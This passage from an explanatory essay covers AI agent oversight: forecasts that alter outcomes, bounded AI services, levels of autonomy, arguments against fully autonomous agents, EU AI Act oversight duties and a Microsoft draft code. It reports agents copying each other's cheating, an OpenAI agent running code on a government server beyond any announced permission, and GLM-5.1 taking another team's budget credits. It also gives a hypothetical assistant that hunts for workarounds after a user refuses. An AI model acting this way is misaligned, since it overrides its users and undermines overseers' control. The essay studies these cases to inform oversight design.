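The Predictor's answers also affect the world, as traffic forecasts do. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. If 100 cars a minute would cross the bridge when nobody saw a forecast, the system would forecast 100. By the earlier formula, publishing that number would cut the traffic to 50. The forecast would then be badly wrong, though the system would not have chosen it to steer drivers.

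The 2026 design instead looks for forecasts that remain correct after publication. Sometimes several forecasts meet this condition. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the withdrawals that ruin it, while a forecast that it will survive may keep depositors calm. The software around the Predictor then chooses one using explicit, auditable rules, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. If the rules favor the survival forecast, the people who wrote them have decided to influence depositors, even though the choice seems sensible.

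### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different way to get general abilities without a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He starts from the fact that people produce AI systems through research and development, and that AI can increasingly do the tasks involved. Automating those tasks leads to better AI and to services for more and more human tasks. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services.

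In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a 2019 talk, Drexler equates general intelligence with the automated development of new services, so no single system has to be general. If a user needed advice on Hungarian contract law and no service offered it, the development process would create one that did. The process could also build agents, but progress would not depend on them.

Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would qualify, even though it requires detailed knowledge of history, engineering and much else. So would an agent trained by reinforcement learning to complete one episode and stop. A mail system built this way might use one service to sort messages, another to draft replies and a third to detect fraud, each stopping once it delivered its output.

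The way AI companies now build agents partly fits this picture. OpenAI's research system does separate, well-defined tasks under human direction, so AI is speeding up AI research without a single agent in charge of it. But the same general model often fills many roles, so a flaw in that model can appear in all of them. Memory and scheduling also weaken time limits. The nightly mail assistant runs for only a few minutes, but its notes let it pursue an aim across hundreds of runs, over months. And services that share records can influence each other in ways nobody planned, as Vaid's agents did when they copied each other's cheating.

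Dividing work into services affects the harness more than the model. It also requires someone to define each task and combine the results, which is much of the work people want agents to take over. A person who wants to make money and does not care how would still prefer one open-ended agent. The approach therefore relies on both developers and users to keep the tasks bounded, since a user can make a short service permanent by running it repeatedly on a timer.

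### Choosing a level of autonomy

Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales back to one with ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | A mail assistant at this level |
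|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | Archives a message when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any point | Sorts half the inbox while the user sorts the rest |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks about the user's knowledge and preferences | Asks which newsletters the user reads, then sorts them |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only for failures, risky steps and required approvals | Archives alone but asks before deleting |
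| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only monitor it or switch it off | Runs every night and keeps a log |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its capability. The thirty-day mail rule supports this argument because it runs at level 5 with almost no ability, while a developer can hold the most capable model at level 1. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a competing scale by Morris and colleagues, in which higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI systems approach general intelligence. The two views are compatible if capability determines which levels work well and people choose among them.

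Users, as well as developers, also help determine an agent's level of autonomy. A user who approves every request without reading it turns a level 4 agent into something close to level 5. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list meaningless approval as an open problem at level 4. It can be a serious one, as when Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. Lower levels also take more of the user's time, so users always have a reason to move to higher ones.

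The scale also covers only one aspect of agency. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes regulating agency separately from intelligence, and measures agency by independent operation, goal persistence and preference rigidity (how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks). A level 4 assistant might ask before deleting a folder, accept the user's refusal, and then look for another way to free up the same space. It would be very persistent despite having little independence on the scale. Developers could train it to give up sooner, but it would then finish fewer of the long tasks that make agents valuable.

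### The case against full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) would rule out the most autonomous agents, those that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people set in advance. Its main argument is that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. A reader may notice an error in a displayed answer, but an agent that writes its own programs can spread an error through every system it reaches. The paper also draws a lesson from a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers wrongly showed a large Soviet missile attack and people discovered the mistake by checking other sources.

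One reply is that autonomy is a poor measure of risk unless access is also considered. An agent that writes and runs any program it likes on a sealed computer may be less dangerous than one that can only approve payments. Mitchell and colleagues' definition partly accounts for this, since a sealed computer is itself a limit, but the rule then depends on whether the limit holds. An OpenAI agent ran its own instructions on an Australian government server, though OpenAI had never announced a decision to let it do so. A ban on fully autonomous agents would have to cover agents whose limits fail as well as those built without limits.

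Human control is also less useful where people are slow or inattentive. A power grid may need to respond to a fault within a fraction of a second, and waiting for approval could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent. This supports automatic responses more than full autonomy, because engineers can specify in advance which switches the system may open. Banning full autonomy would sacrifice less usefulness than it seems, since most tasks do not require an agent without limits. Enforcement would be the harder problem, because every developer would have to comply, including anyone who can run an open model in a loop of a dozen lines of code.

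### European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. An ordinary mail assistant is not high-risk, but one that ranks job applications probably is. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The safeguards must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

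Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve every decision, so a recruiter could have the power to reject an AI system's shortlist but never use that power. A separate article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but no law can guarantee that those people pay attention. The rules govern who has authority over decisions and how the product is designed. They take staff time and work only if both the provider and the employer comply.

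The act originally scheduled these duties to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The duties for providers of general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers the most capable models, lists operating autonomously, planning over long periods and using tools among the capabilities that can create large-scale risks. It also treats a model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight as sources of risk. Companies that sign the code have to assess the risk of losing control of a model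 and test the model with tools and surrounding software like those it will have when deployed.

This last requirement matters because the duties fall on the model's provider, while much of a system's agency comes from the harness, which a customer may write. Realistic tests can show the provider what its customers could build, though a customer may later write a better harness than the one tested. Testing costs money and can delay a release. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the act's requirements in some other way.

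### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models, which BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links to growing concern in the industry. Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task it could complete only by getting around the rules.

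In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' budget task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped, as Microsoft's draft would require, while GLM-5.1 took another team's credits. A customer who cares only about finished tasks might prefer GLM-5.1, at least until taking the credits causes trouble with the other team. Microsoft will therefore be asking its models to leave some tasks unfinished that competitors' models would complete.

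The draft is meant to shape a model's dispositions during training, before permissions or approval apply. If it works, the model will keep those dispositions in any harness, including one whose developer forgot to block a dangerous command. But a written priority can't block a command the way a software limit can, and training can produce dispositions that differ from what the developers wrote. When the draft was published, Microsoft had not yet used it in training. Once it has, outside researchers could test the result by blocking the approved route to a goal and recording how often the model stops.
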